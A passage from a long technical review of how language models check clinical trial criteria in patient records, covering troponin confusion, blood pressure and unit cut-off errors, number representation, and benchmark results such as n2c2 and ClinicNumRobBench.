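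The table gives each method's MCC, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. "Heart biomarkers" are troponin T, troponin I and CK-MB, which damaged heart muscle releases.

| Questions about | Rules alone | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Raised heart biomarkers | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Electrocardiogram | not tested | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Heart ultrasound | not tested | 0.86 | 0.86 |
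| Heart MRI | not tested | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| All 600 questions | not tested | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The model was far better than the rules at finding symptoms, which doctors mostly record in notes, but clearly worse on the biomarkers. Gaspar and colleagues traced the biomarker failures to two mistakes but do not report how often each occurred. The model mistook one form of troponin for the other, even though the prompt specified which to look for. It also assigned a form when the record listed only "troponin".

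The hybrid avoided both by taking troponin results directly from the laboratory data, where each test had its own code. The rule engine also rejected some evidence from outside the permitted dates that the model had accepted. The improvement on biomarkers is clear even with 25 patients, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.46–0.61 for the model and 0.72–0.94 for the hybrid). The intervals for all 600 questions overlap, so the overall gain is less certain.

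The hybrid did no better than the model alone at the final task of classifying the patients, and each classified 23 of 25 correctly. The model alone called two "probable" cases "definite". The hybrid made that mistake once and marked another probable case as "not present". Only one of the 25 patients did not have myocarditis by the reference standard, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

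The reference answers also favoured the model somewhat. A fourth clinician and an epidemiologist reviewed the questions where the model disagreed with the three clinicians, and corrected the clinicians' answers to 23 of them. Without these corrections, the model's overall MCC falls from 0.78 to 0.70. The reviewers did not check questions where the model and the clinicians agreed, so any shared mistakes remained.

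### Why the confusion happens

Gaspar and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 represents "troponin", "troponin T" and "troponin I" by nearly identical vectors, or embeddings. Researchers often measure how close two vectors $u$ and $v$ are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

They report no such measurement, however, and nobody else seems to have published one for these terms in Llama 3. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which compared ways of scoring the similarity of medical phrases. One method gave "bladder" and "head-and-neck" a score of 0.77, but gave "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", which mean the same thing, only 0.74. So vectors can be close for terms with different meanings, but these scores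 came from separate programs for comparing phrases, not from Llama.

Close vectors would not prove the explanation either, because a model can use a small difference between two vectors, and the letter "T" or "I" is still in the text it reads. It would help to give the model one line with a labelled troponin I result and ask whether troponin T is raised. If it fails, it cannot distinguish the two tests even in a short text. If it succeeds, the long records or the missing labels are more likely causes of the confusion.

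The way the study combined answers may have added errors. The model answered each question separately for every portion of a long record, and a "yes" from any portion made the final answer "yes". If the chance of a false "yes" is $p$ for each of $n$ portions, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false final answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A 5% chance per portion comes to about 40% over ten portions. The model did well on symptoms under the same procedure, so the procedure cannot be the whole explanation. It may still have made each confusion between troponins more damaging.

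Clinicians' language is another possible cause. Gaspar and colleagues note that doctors often use the troponin terms interchangeably, which would give a model less context for telling them apart, but they did not measure this effect either. Some doctors in the study by Jia and colleagues also used loose wording, writing only abbreviations. When one record gave "DKA" (diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes), the system answered "diabetes" and "chronic pancreatitis" and missed the complication.

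Experts' labels can blur the same boundaries. In the heart study that Tomar and colleagues reanalysed, the second review classed only 169 of the original 333 MIs as type 1, and most of the rest as type 2 or as injury without a shortage of blood. A model trained on the original labels would learn to call some injuries MI.

Missing detail is the cause of confusion with the strongest experimental support. In 73 of the notes that Wang and colleagues used, the evidence for the final diagnosis was incomplete, so physicians added one plausible observation to each, such as a bacterial culture result for a patient with bacterial pneumonia. This change alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 32.8% to 54.7%, or from 26.0% to 58.9% when the model also had the diagnostic criteria. Some improvement was likely, because the physicians chose each observation to support the correct answer. But missing detail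 was not the only problem, since the model still missed more than 40% of these diagnoses after the addition.

The incomplete notes also show how models handle missing evidence. With the diagnostic criteria, GPT-4 Turbo reached the right diagnosis in 19 of the 73 cases, stopped early in 13, and did neither in the other 41. In some cases it relied on very weak evidence, such as treating a cough as proof of bacterial pneumonia. Wang and colleagues counted stopping early as a failure, but in trial screening "not enough information" would often have been the right answer.

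A lack of medical knowledge seems a weaker explanation, because in Wu and colleagues' test, the three models with extra medical training scored no higher than the best general models of similar size.

Different causes need different remedies. A newer model may reliably separate troponin T from troponin I when the record labels them, as Gaspar and colleagues expect, but no model can recover a label missing from the record. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so it is unknown how often those models still confuse labelled tests.

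### When the distinction matters

Gaspar and colleagues also ask whether models always need to separate such similar concepts. Their results suggest not, since the model confused the two troponins but still classified 23 of 25 patients correctly. If a case definition accepts a raised level of either troponin, mistaking one for the other does not affect the classification.

The form does matter when it would change the answer. With the study's cut-offs of 0.01 ng/mL for troponin T and 0.015 ng/mL for troponin I, the possibilities are:

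| Result, in ng/mL | If troponin T | If troponin I |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | not raised | not raised |
| above 0.01, up to 0.015 | raised | not raised |
| above 0.015 | raised | raised |

A program could therefore treat an unlabelled troponin result of 0.4 as raised, and ask whether a result is troponin T or I only when it falls in the narrow middle band. This works for a single result but not for tracking change over time. A troponin T result from one hospital followed by a troponin I result from another may look like a rise even if the patient's condition has not changed.

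Whether confusing two diagnoses matters also depends on the task. If a trial accepts STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina, confusing them does no harm. If it requires an MI, mistaking unstable angina for either of the others matters, because unstable angina is not an MI. In patient care, a small difference in wording can decide the treatment. Wu and colleagues give the example of damage to the wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery. Bleeding within the wall near the heart calls for surgery, while a tear further down is usually treated with drugs.

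Before testing a model, whoever writes a criterion can replace each diagnosis or test in it with the most closely related ones and check whether the answer changes. If the answer never changes, the criterion can name the broader group instead, which removes a source of error. If a replacement changes the answer, the prompt and the test cases need to cover that pair.

### The invented record: troponin and MI

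The woman's troponin result of 0.012 ng/mL falls in the middle band, where the study's cut-offs count it as raised for troponin T but not for troponin I. The record does not include which form was measured, so the right answer is "not enough information". The laboratory could resolve this by confirming which test it ran. A screener who follows the current definition of MI would then use that test's limit for women instead of the study's fixed values.

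It is also unclear whether she had an MI in the past six months. According to a note, she was "treated for ACS" four months ago, but ACS includes unstable angina as well as MI. A model that answers "met" has read ACS as MI. "Not met" would be just as unfounded, because many people with ACS have had an MI.

Her troponin result does not help, because it is undated and may not belong to that illness, and a single value cannot show the rise or fall needed to diagnose an MI. A discharge letter from four months ago would probably show whether she meets the criterion. She meets it if the letter records a STEMI or NSTEMI caused by a clot in a coronary artery, but not if it records unstable angina and she has had no other heart attack in the past six months.

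## How models misjudge a value against a cut-off

The woman's record names her blood pressure and gives the numbers, so the model has no diagnosis or test to mix up, as it could with her heart attack or her troponin. It can still answer "Is her blood pressure at or above 140/90?" incorrectly, because that question contains several smaller ones.

Take the reading from her last visit, 138/92. A correct comparison goes through five steps:

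1. **Find the value.** The record holds two readings, 138/92 from the last visit and 134/82 from today.
2. **Tie each number to its measurement.** 138 is the systolic pressure and 92 is the diastolic pressure.
3. **Settle the unit.** The reading and the cut-off are both in millimetres of mercury, so nothing needs converting.
4. **Apply the direction and the boundary.** 138 is below 140, and 92 is above 90.
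5. **Join the parts.** Under this criterion, one number at or above its cut-off is enough.

$$(138 \ge 140)\ \text{or}\ (92 \ge 90) \;=\; \text{false or true} \;=\; \text{true}$$

The reading meets the criterion through the diastolic value alone. A model that checks only the systolic value answers "not met", even though it correctly treats 138 as below 140.

### The right comparison on the wrong reading

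Some errors that look numerical come from choosing the wrong value to compare with the cut-off. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a 67-year-old man whose clinic reading of 140/90 was 19 months old and whose home readings were 124/76. The system flagged uncontrolled hypertension and recommended starting ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The clinic reading did meet the 140/90 cut-off, but the system relied on it over home readings that suggested his blood pressure was controlled.

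This mistake is easy to make with blood pressure because one patient may have dozens of readings, taken in different places and under different conditions. A model can also lose the link between the two numbers in a reading. In a note that reads "BP 138/92, HR 88", only the order and the slash show that 92 is the diastolic pressure, and only the letters "HR" show that 88 is a heart rate.

### Units and powers of ten

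Laboratories report troponin in different units. Suppose a result is 12 ng/L and the cut-off is 0.015 ng/mL. Anyone who ignores the units would think the result is 800 times the cut-off, when it is actually 0.012 ng/mL, which is below it.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied this kind of comparison in seven open-weight models, using questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They measured how close two quantities are by a margin:

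$$QM = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numbers, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. The margin is positive if the first quantity is larger and close to zero if the two are nearly equal. The models did well when the margin was large, but their accuracy fell sharply near zero. With logarithms to base 10, the troponin example has a margin of about −0.10:

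$$\log 12 - \log 0.015 + \log 1 - \log 1000 \approx -0.10$$

That falls inside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 that Sasaki and colleagues treated as close to the boundary.

If a model converted both quantities to one unit, its preference should depend on the margin between them. In one small model, Qwen3-4B, the margin explained only about 2% of the variation in preference among the close cases, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. When these cues point in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, as they do for 12 ng/L and 0.015 ng/mL, the model has little basis for choosing. Sasaki and colleagues also altered the internal signals for these cues, and the answers shifted accordingly.

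The tests covered only lengths and masses, and the models gave short answers without written reasoning. A model that writes out "12 ng/L = 0.012 ng/mL" before answering may well avoid the problem.

Models also make mistakes when they compare a number written with a power of ten to one written out in full. A laboratory may report the same platelet count as 95 × 10⁹ per litre or as 95,000 per microlitre. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92%. Seven small open-weight models scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The models made no errors when both numbers had the same notation.

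### Is 140 "above 140"?

A value exactly on the cut-off depends entirely on the wording:

| Wording | 139 | 140 | 141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 140, more than 140 | no | no | yes |
| at or above 140, at least 140 | no | yes | yes |
| below 140, less than 140 | yes | no | no |
| at or below 140, not more than 140 | yes | yes | no |

Clinical rules often include the cut-off value itself, whether it is a minimum or a maximum. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of qSOFA, a quick score for the risk of sepsis. It counts a breathing rate of 22 or more and a systolic pressure of 100 or less, so a patient with exactly 22 and exactly 100 scores on both. People also get cut-offs wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports that a calculator in a widely used test set had a blood urea cut-off of "above 19" instead of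 "above 20".

Models also change cut-offs when they restate guidelines. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 statements about European heart guidelines that an automated checker had already accepted, and found five errors. Two statements gave a limit of 175 beats per minute for episodes of fast heart rhythm, instead of the guideline's 170. Another gave a systolic blood pressure target that left out 130, which the guideline's range includes. The other two widened a rule about who may exercise and overstated the strength of a recommendation. All five altered guideline content rather than inventing it, and errors this small are easy to miss. The estimated error rate among all 14,274 accepted statements was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

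A model may fail to apply a cut-off even when given the correct one. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) supplied the relevant guideline, either whole or as an excerpt. Models misapplied cut-offs, subgroup rules and contraindications at rates of 0.82% and 1.99% in the two set-ups. Typically, they gave more weight to a striking detail in the patient's story than to a laboratory limit or timing rule stated explicitly in the guideline. A note that describes a patient's blood pressure as "well controlled" but records 146/92 might mislead a model in the same way.

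The record can also give a range instead of a value. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 49 open models could tell if one sentence proved a second, contradicted it or left it undecided. For example, "Rasik walked less than 80 m" leaves it undecided whether he walked less than 20 m. On 9,120 pairs with phrases such as "more than" and "not more than", DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on this kind of task, was the most accurate at 69%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 58%. Most models recognised fewer than 30% of the undecided cases, and two recognised none.

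In screening, this would lead a model to answer "met" or "not met" when the correct answer is "not enough information". For example, if a note records only that systolic pressure "stayed below 150", nobody can tell whether it reached 140. However, the models were small and answered without written reasoning, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Joining systolic and diastolic

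The last step needs a rule for combining two answers. The table shows how three rules treat four readings against 140/90.

| Reading | Either number is enough | Both numbers are needed | Systolic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138/92 | met | not met | not met |
| 142/86 | met | not met | met |
| 142/94 | met | met | met |
| 134/82 | not met | not met | not met |

If a model wrongly answers "not met" for 138/92, it may have used "and" instead of "or", or it may have ignored the diastolic value. Testing it on 142/86 distinguishes these explanations. Testing it on 142/94 or 134/82 doesn't help, because the correct rule and both wrong ones give the same answer. A test made up mostly of clearly high and clearly normal readings could therefore miss either error.

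There is little direct evidence on how often models misjudge a value against a cut-off. In a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, chatbots often joined all their criteria with only "and" or only "or", but the chatbots were writing database queries, not judging readings.

### A test on hospital vital signs

The closest test of these steps on patient data is ClinicNumRobBench, which Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, published in April 2026. They took vital signs such as blood pressure, heart rate and temperature from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. The test covers 200 patients with between one and 50 sets of measurements each. Every patient's measurements appear in three formats:

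- labelled fields, as in a database export
- one fixed sentence pattern, with full names and units
- note-style text, with wording taken from real patient notes, including abbreviations and missing units.

The questions cover four operations. In retrieval, the model finds one value at a stated time. In arithmetic, it calculates a value, such as the difference between systolic and diastolic pressure. In comparison, it identifies when a vital sign first went above or below a threshold, or when it was highest or lowest. In aggregation, it counts the records that meet a condition, such as a fast heart rate. All the models were told to think step by step.

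Nguyen and colleagues count 17 models, including Qwen3-8B twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. With it on, the model writes a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning steps) before it answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 17.

| Model | Retrieval, fields | Comparison, fields | Comparison, notes | Counting, fields | Counting, notes |
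|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 95.30 | 83.03 | 82.59 | 71.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 100 | 94.33 | 77.28 | 76.62 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.58 | 93.74 | 79.37 | 73.63 | 61.69 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 86.67 | 72.22 | 78.61 | 62.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 99.58 | 71.28 | 59.61 | 76.62 | 60.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 63.45 | 40.47 | 41.79 | 30.85 |
| MedGemma 4B | 97.50 | 1.56 | 1.83 | 15.92 | 15.42 |

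All seven models easily found a single value in labelled fields. Comparing and counting were much harder, and note-style text made them harder still for nearly every model. Presenting the data in fixed sentences made little difference to the stronger models, so prose itself was not the obstacle.

In labelled fields, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's comparison score by 23 points but did not change its counting score. Medical training often lowered scores. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, almost never answered a comparison question correctly. But two medical models built on Llama 3.1 8B, UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1, did better than their base model in labelled fields. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because their medical training included written reasoning.

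In the fixed sentences, nine of the 14 systems with a published breakdown scored lowest on questions about the first drop below a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that models confuse the direction of the inequality or choose the wrong record. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which were among the strongest systems, answered all 72 of these questions correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the fixed sentences one feature at a time and repeated the counting task to find out which features of notes lower scores. Changing the punctuation or order had little effect. Abbreviations and missing units lowered scores the most, and together they cut Gemma 3 4B's score from 44% to 31%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 82% to 79%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 72% on full note-style text, so these two features explain less than a third of its 10-point loss.

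Length may explain some of the rest, since the note-style records were on average almost three times as long as the fixed sentences. Errors in the test may also contribute. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 note-style samples by hand and found that 4 did not carry over the original measurements correctly.

### Searching for a value and comparing it

The comparison scores do not measure how often a model gets an inequality wrong, because other mistakes also make an answer wrong. To find when systolic pressure first exceeded 140, a model has to go through up to 50 records in order, pick out the systolic reading in each, stop at the first one above 140 and copy its date and time exactly.

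Small reading errors add up over such a search, just as false answers can over the portions of a long record. GPT-5 retrieved single values from note-style text with 98.75% accuracy. If its errors are independent, the chance that it reads ten values without a mistake is

$$0.9875^{10} \approx 0.88.$$

Not every misreading would change the final answer, but imperfect reading could account for a good part of GPT-5's lower score on notes.

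GPT-4.1-mini's results by question type support this view. In labelled fields, it answered 190 of the 191 threshold questions correctly. Its other 17 errors were all on questions about the highest or lowest value, which have no cut-off. Some of those answers may have been correct but marked wrong, because a patient's highest heart rate can occur at two different times and exact matching may accept only one. In note-style text, the same model's accuracy on threshold questions fell to between 80% and 85%. The inequalities had not changed, so the loss must come mostly from reading and searching the text.

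Random answers to a plain yes-or-no comparison would be right about half the time, so MedGemma's score of 1.56% points to a failure in the search or in the form of the answer. It does not show that the model ranks 138 above 140.

The test also leaves out two of the five steps. Its threshold questions use only "exceed" and "drop below", never "at or above", so they cannot show whether a model includes the cut-off value itself when it should. They also cover systolic and diastolic pressure separately, so a model never has to combine the two.

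Nguyen and colleagues state that the test has 1,624 questions, but their counts for the four operations (240, 600, 383 and 201) add up to 1,424. The published percentages fit these counts, so the stated total is probably an error that does not affect the scores.

NumericBench, an earlier general test, also mixes searching with comparing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, asked questions such as which position between the 20th and the 80th holds the smallest number in a list. Each question had eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. GPT-4o scored 30.6% on comparisons in number lists and 33.0% in tables of share prices, while people scored 100%. But the share-price tables ran to about 27,000 tokens, and GPT-4o scored only 41.7% even when it just had to retrieve items from a number list. These scores are a reason not to give a model a long table of results,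 but they are weak evidence of how well it compares one reading with one cut-off.

### How models represent numbers

The problem starts when software splits text into tokens. Many models use a method that merges characters that often occur together, regardless of their numerical meaning. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of 12345, which may become a single token, while 12346 becomes "123" and "46", so two neighbouring numbers are represented quite differently. Llama 3 avoids some of this by splitting numbers into groups of up to three digits, and a systolic pressure such as 138 fits into one group.

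Models are more prone to error with decimals. *Number Cookbook* (2024) noted that models capable of difficult mathematics could still answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. According to Ni, the tokenizer leaves "11" and "9" as separate tokens after the decimal point, and the model compares those. Written reasoning does not always help. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B compared 9.11 with 9.8 by working through the digits in order, reasoned that 11 is greater than 8 and chose 9.11.

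In a clinic, the same mistake would place a creatinine of 1.12 mg/dL above a cut-off of 1.5, because 12 is greater than 5. The risk arises when the result and the cut-off have different numbers of decimal places, so writing the cut-off as 1.50 would remove the mismatch. Blood pressure readings don't have this problem because they are whole numbers.

Yuchi and colleagues trained simple statistical programs, called probes, to read a number's size from a model's internal state. In Mistral-7B, the typical error was about 2.3% on simple artificial text and 19% on scientific papers. For a blood pressure of 140 mmHg, a 2.3% error is about 3 mmHg, so a rough sense of size is too imprecise for borderline values such as 138 against a cut-off of 140.

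Models also seem to represent numbers in a more exact way. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. The model was right about 94% of the time when only the last digit differed, and closeness had no significant effect on its errors. This suggests that it stores numbers digit by digit and not only as points on a scale. A borderline value is therefore not necessarily harder to judge than any other when the numbers are plain whole numbers. Closeness mattered in the tests with mixed units and mixed notation, where comparing the digits alone is not enough.

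A model may also contain the information needed to answer correctly but still give the wrong answer. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe to read which of two numbers in different notations was larger, and it was right at least 93% of the time in each of the seven small models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The models' written answers were right 50% to 70% of the time, and two of the models almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. Further training on such questions reduced the weakness, raising the average score from 57% to 92%.

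Li and colleagues suggest further causes, including too few numerical examples in training and the fact that models write an answer from its first digit to its last. They did not test these causes separately. Writing order matters for addition, because digits are carried from right to left, but it seems less relevant to deciding whether 92 is at least 90.

### Which errors remain in late 2026

The most recent broad test of basic number skills covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, which newer models had overtaken by December 2026. In August, Ni reported their results on the *Number Cookbook* tasks, which mix comparison with arithmetic, rounding and counting digits. GPT-5.4 got 77% exactly right on numbers of ordinary length and 40% on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82% to 50%. The scores on ordinary-length numbers are more relevant here because clinical values rarely have more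 than a few digits, but they include many tasks that screening never needs.

When Ni switched Gemini 3 from minimal to high reasoning, its score rose from 63% to 85% on longer numbers but fell from 93% to 86% on ordinary ones. High reasoning also used about 21 times as many tokens. Turning up reasoning is therefore not a safe general fix for simple comparisons.

A strong model is now unlikely to misorder two whole numbers, for example by placing 138 above 140. GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, made only one mistake in 191 threshold questions on labelled fields, and those questions also required a search. It is unclear whether the best current models still make the 9.11 error. Ni describes it as a lasting result of how models split numbers, but gives no error rate for short decimals in the 2026 models. Testing a particular model on a few dozen pairs such as 1.12 and 1.5 would show whether that model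 makes the error.

In 2026, some models still had trouble searching through many values. On one set of number-list questions from NumericBench, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Gemini 3 about 66% to 69%, and Claude Opus 4.6 33.9%. A model's overall reputation is thus a poor guide to how it will handle a long table of laboratory results.

The most recent evidence concerns errors about the cut-off itself. Two studies from November 2026 found that models misstated heart-rate limits and let the patient's story override laboratory limits. The error rates were low, roughly 1% to 3%, but the studies covered general guideline questions, and rates may well be higher for borderline patients. No published test seems to cover how the strongest models of late 2026 handle mixed units, or the choice between "and" and "or" when applying a cut-off to a reading such as 138/92. Using code for the comparison would prevent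 errors in the inequality, but, as Ni points out, the model must still extract the right number and unit.

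## Checking criteria across a whole patient record

Finding a blood pressure reading of 138/92 in a hospital record can take more work than judging it. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to list every source that might answer questions about three patients with implanted heart devices. A question about medical history had 89 possible sources on average, from about 25 for one patient to 157 for another. The models could get an answer from only 42% of those sources.

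### Negation, dates and corrected results

A long record often includes symptoms noted only as absent. It may give the order of events without exact dates, or include a test result that was withdrawn in a later note. He and colleagues give examples of all three in their October 2026 comparison of two models, JEV and Qwen Flash. JEV picks one answer from a fixed list and gives each option a probability, but does not write text. Qwen Flash is an ordinary language model that had to answer from the same list.

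One note listed chest pain among several lines of symptoms that the patient denied. JEV read the denial correctly, but Qwen Flash answered that the patient had chest pain. Another question was whether symptoms of pancreatitis had started shortly before the patient came to hospital. The note gave the sequence of events, and Qwen Flash followed it, but JEV answered that there was not enough information. JEV also took an abnormal platelet count as evidence of a blood disorder, although a later note recorded the result as a probable error.

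He and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the models' answers, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

### The 2018 test, criterion by criterion

The best-known public test on whole records is the 2018 n2c2 competition. It has 13 criteria and covers 288 patients with diabetes, each with two to five clinical notes. Competitors developed their systems on 202 patients, and the organisers scored those systems on the other 86.

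In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on those 86 patients without training it on the task or showing it solved examples. The main score, overall micro-F1, pools the judgements on all 13 criteria and averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". GPT-4 scored 0.93 using definitions that the researchers had refined, compared with 0.91 for the best system from 2018, which relied on handwritten rules.

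The table shows five of the criteria. Its last two columns show the average of the two F1 scores for each criterion. The 2018 figures come from *Clinical trial cohort selection using Large Language Models on n2c2 Challenges* (Tai and Tannier, 2025).

| Criterion | Patients who met it | GPT-4 missed | GPT-4 wrongly passed | GPT-4 score | Best 2018 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI in the past six months | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
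| Advanced coronary artery disease | 45 | 4 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Major complication of diabetes | 43 | 7 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| HbA1c between 6.5% and 9.5% | 35 | 4 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Creatinine above normal | 24 | 4 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

GPT-4 had the same error rate, 8.1%, on the three diagnosis criteria (21 errors in 258 judgements) and the two numerical ones (14 in 172). It matched or beat the 2018 systems on the diagnoses and fell slightly behind them on the numbers. Each gap amounts to a few patients at most, though the pattern would make sense because fixed rules handle numbers well.

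The result for recent MI is especially uncertain. There were only eight cases and GPT-4 found six, so the 95% confidence interval for the share it would find runs from about 41% to 93%. The way Wornow and colleagues combined the notes may also have affected the result. GPT-4 judged each note separately, and for this criterion they used its answer on the most recent note from the past six months. If that note left out an MI described in an earlier one, they would have recorded the criterion as "not met".

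For HbA1c and creatinine, a patient was counted as meeting the criterion if any one note was judged "met". This fits the n2c2 wording for HbA1c, which accepts any value in the range. A patient with 7.2% two years ago and 10.4% today therefore meets the criterion, although in many trials only the current value would count. Two clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's explanations said that using outdated laboratory values, such as old HbA1c results, was among its most common errors.

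Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since the experts who set them often disagreed. When the labels marked GPT-4's decision as wrong, the reviewing clinicians still judged 67% of its explanations fully correct.

Smaller models can still do much worse than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 is now old. Tai and Tannier tested seven small open-weight models, and the highest F1 scores were 0.41 for recent MI and 0.74 for HbA1c.

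### Reading only the relevant passages

Many systems save time by searching the record first and giving the model only the passages that look relevant. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on n2c2 with MedGemma 27B, a medical model they trained further on the task. Their program compared the criterion's embedding with each passage's and gave the model the ten closest passages. This cut the average input from 5,290 tokens to 1,403 and left the overall score almost unchanged, at 0.89 compared with 0.88 for the full record.

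The effect on single criteria was larger:

| Criterion | Full record | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| MI in the past six months | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Creatinine above normal | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| HbA1c between 6.5% and 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Eight of the 86 patients were MI cases, so only one set of counts fits each exact MI score. Given the full record, the model found five of the eight cases and wrongly flagged no other patients. Given ten passages, it found four and wrongly flagged four others.

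A likely reason is that the passages left out the dates. Each patient's notes begin with a date heading, according to *A rule-based approach to identify patient eligibility criteria for clinical trials*, so a passage from the middle of a note can describe a heart attack without showing the note's date. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, adding the note's date to each passage would be an easy fix.

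### Trial sites in 2025

The n2c2 notes are short and tidy compared with the files that trial staff receive. In *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025) tested a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The test covered 485 patients and 36 trials at 30 American sites. The records averaged 28 pages and included tables, scans and handwriting. The system searched each record for relevant pages and gave images of them to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

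Its accuracy was 87% over 7,021 judgements. It scored 87% on criteria about laboratory values and biomarkers and 86% on those about other illnesses and medical history, so its errors were not concentrated in the numerical criteria.

Using a reasoning model may have helped. Callies and colleagues show an earlier error by GPT-4o on a criterion about FEV1, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second. The trial required a result between 40% and 80% of the expected value. GPT-4o correctly quoted the patient's result as 82%, then stated that it fell within the range.

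The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look because of how the researchers obtained the correct answers. Staff saw the system's answer before they confirmed or changed it. When staff gave only an overall verdict on a patient, the researchers inferred some of the answers from it. In more than 80% of the disagreements, the system had judged a patient ineligible, and Callies and colleagues suspect that staff were reluctant to exclude anyone without checking further. Such reluctance would lower the scores for both kinds of criterion and could hide a real difference between them.

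### A heart registry in 2026

Matheson and colleagues used more reliable reference answers in the main part of their study, published in August 2026. Two certified registry staff answered 232 questions from the records of 25 patients in a national American registry of heart catheter procedures before seeing any model output. The two staff agreed on about 98% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the harder questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones, using only the types of document that experienced staff had chosen for each question.

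The models got 89.6% of the answers right. Before the test, the staff had sorted the questions by how much clinical reasoning each one needed. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers, starting with the simplest kind.

| Kind of question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient received a drug or had an event | 62 | 96% |
| Whether a condition is present | 41 | 95% |
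| Administrative details, such as date of birth | 18 | 94% |
| Laboratory values and measurements | 10 | 90% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 77% |
| Time of an event | 4 | 62% |

On average, the models did better on criteria about whether a patient had a condition than on criteria about measurements, but past heart attacks were a large exception. The models were right about diabetes and hypertension for all 25 patients, but right about whether the patient had ever had a heart attack for only 17. Matheson and colleagues point to heart attacks that patients reported but nobody had confirmed, and to Q waves of uncertain age. Q waves are marks on an electrocardiogram that an old heart attack can leave.

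Accuracy also varied between measurements, with 88% for systolic blood pressure, 91% for creatinine before the procedure and 80% for creatinine after it. The models only had to report each value, so these scores do not measure how well they apply cut-offs. With about 25 patients per question, each figure could easily be ten points too high or too low.

The low score for timing is weak evidence of how well models check criteria such as "in the past six months", because the four timing questions were about the exact times of arrival, discharge, and the start and end of the procedure. Arrival time was right for only 20% of patients, partly because the ambulance, triage and nursing notes can each give a different time.

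The models were instructed to decline when unsure, but they declined only 1% of the time. On the MI question, they answered for all 25 patients and got eight wrong. Carta Healthcare, a company that extracts data for registries, ran the study. It employs two of the four authors, and the other two advise it.

### When the record does not contain the answer

Every question in the registry study had an agreed answer. Trial screening is harder because a substantial share of trial-specific criteria cannot be fully checked from the available records, according to *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling for Scalable Patient-Trial Matching* (2026).

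The n2c2 results do not show how well models notice such gaps. Wornow and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer "not met" when it could not assess a criterion, which matched how the competition labelled most criteria. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* explains that the organisers labelled two criteria "met" by default, assuming that patients spoke English and made their own medical decisions unless the notes showed otherwise.

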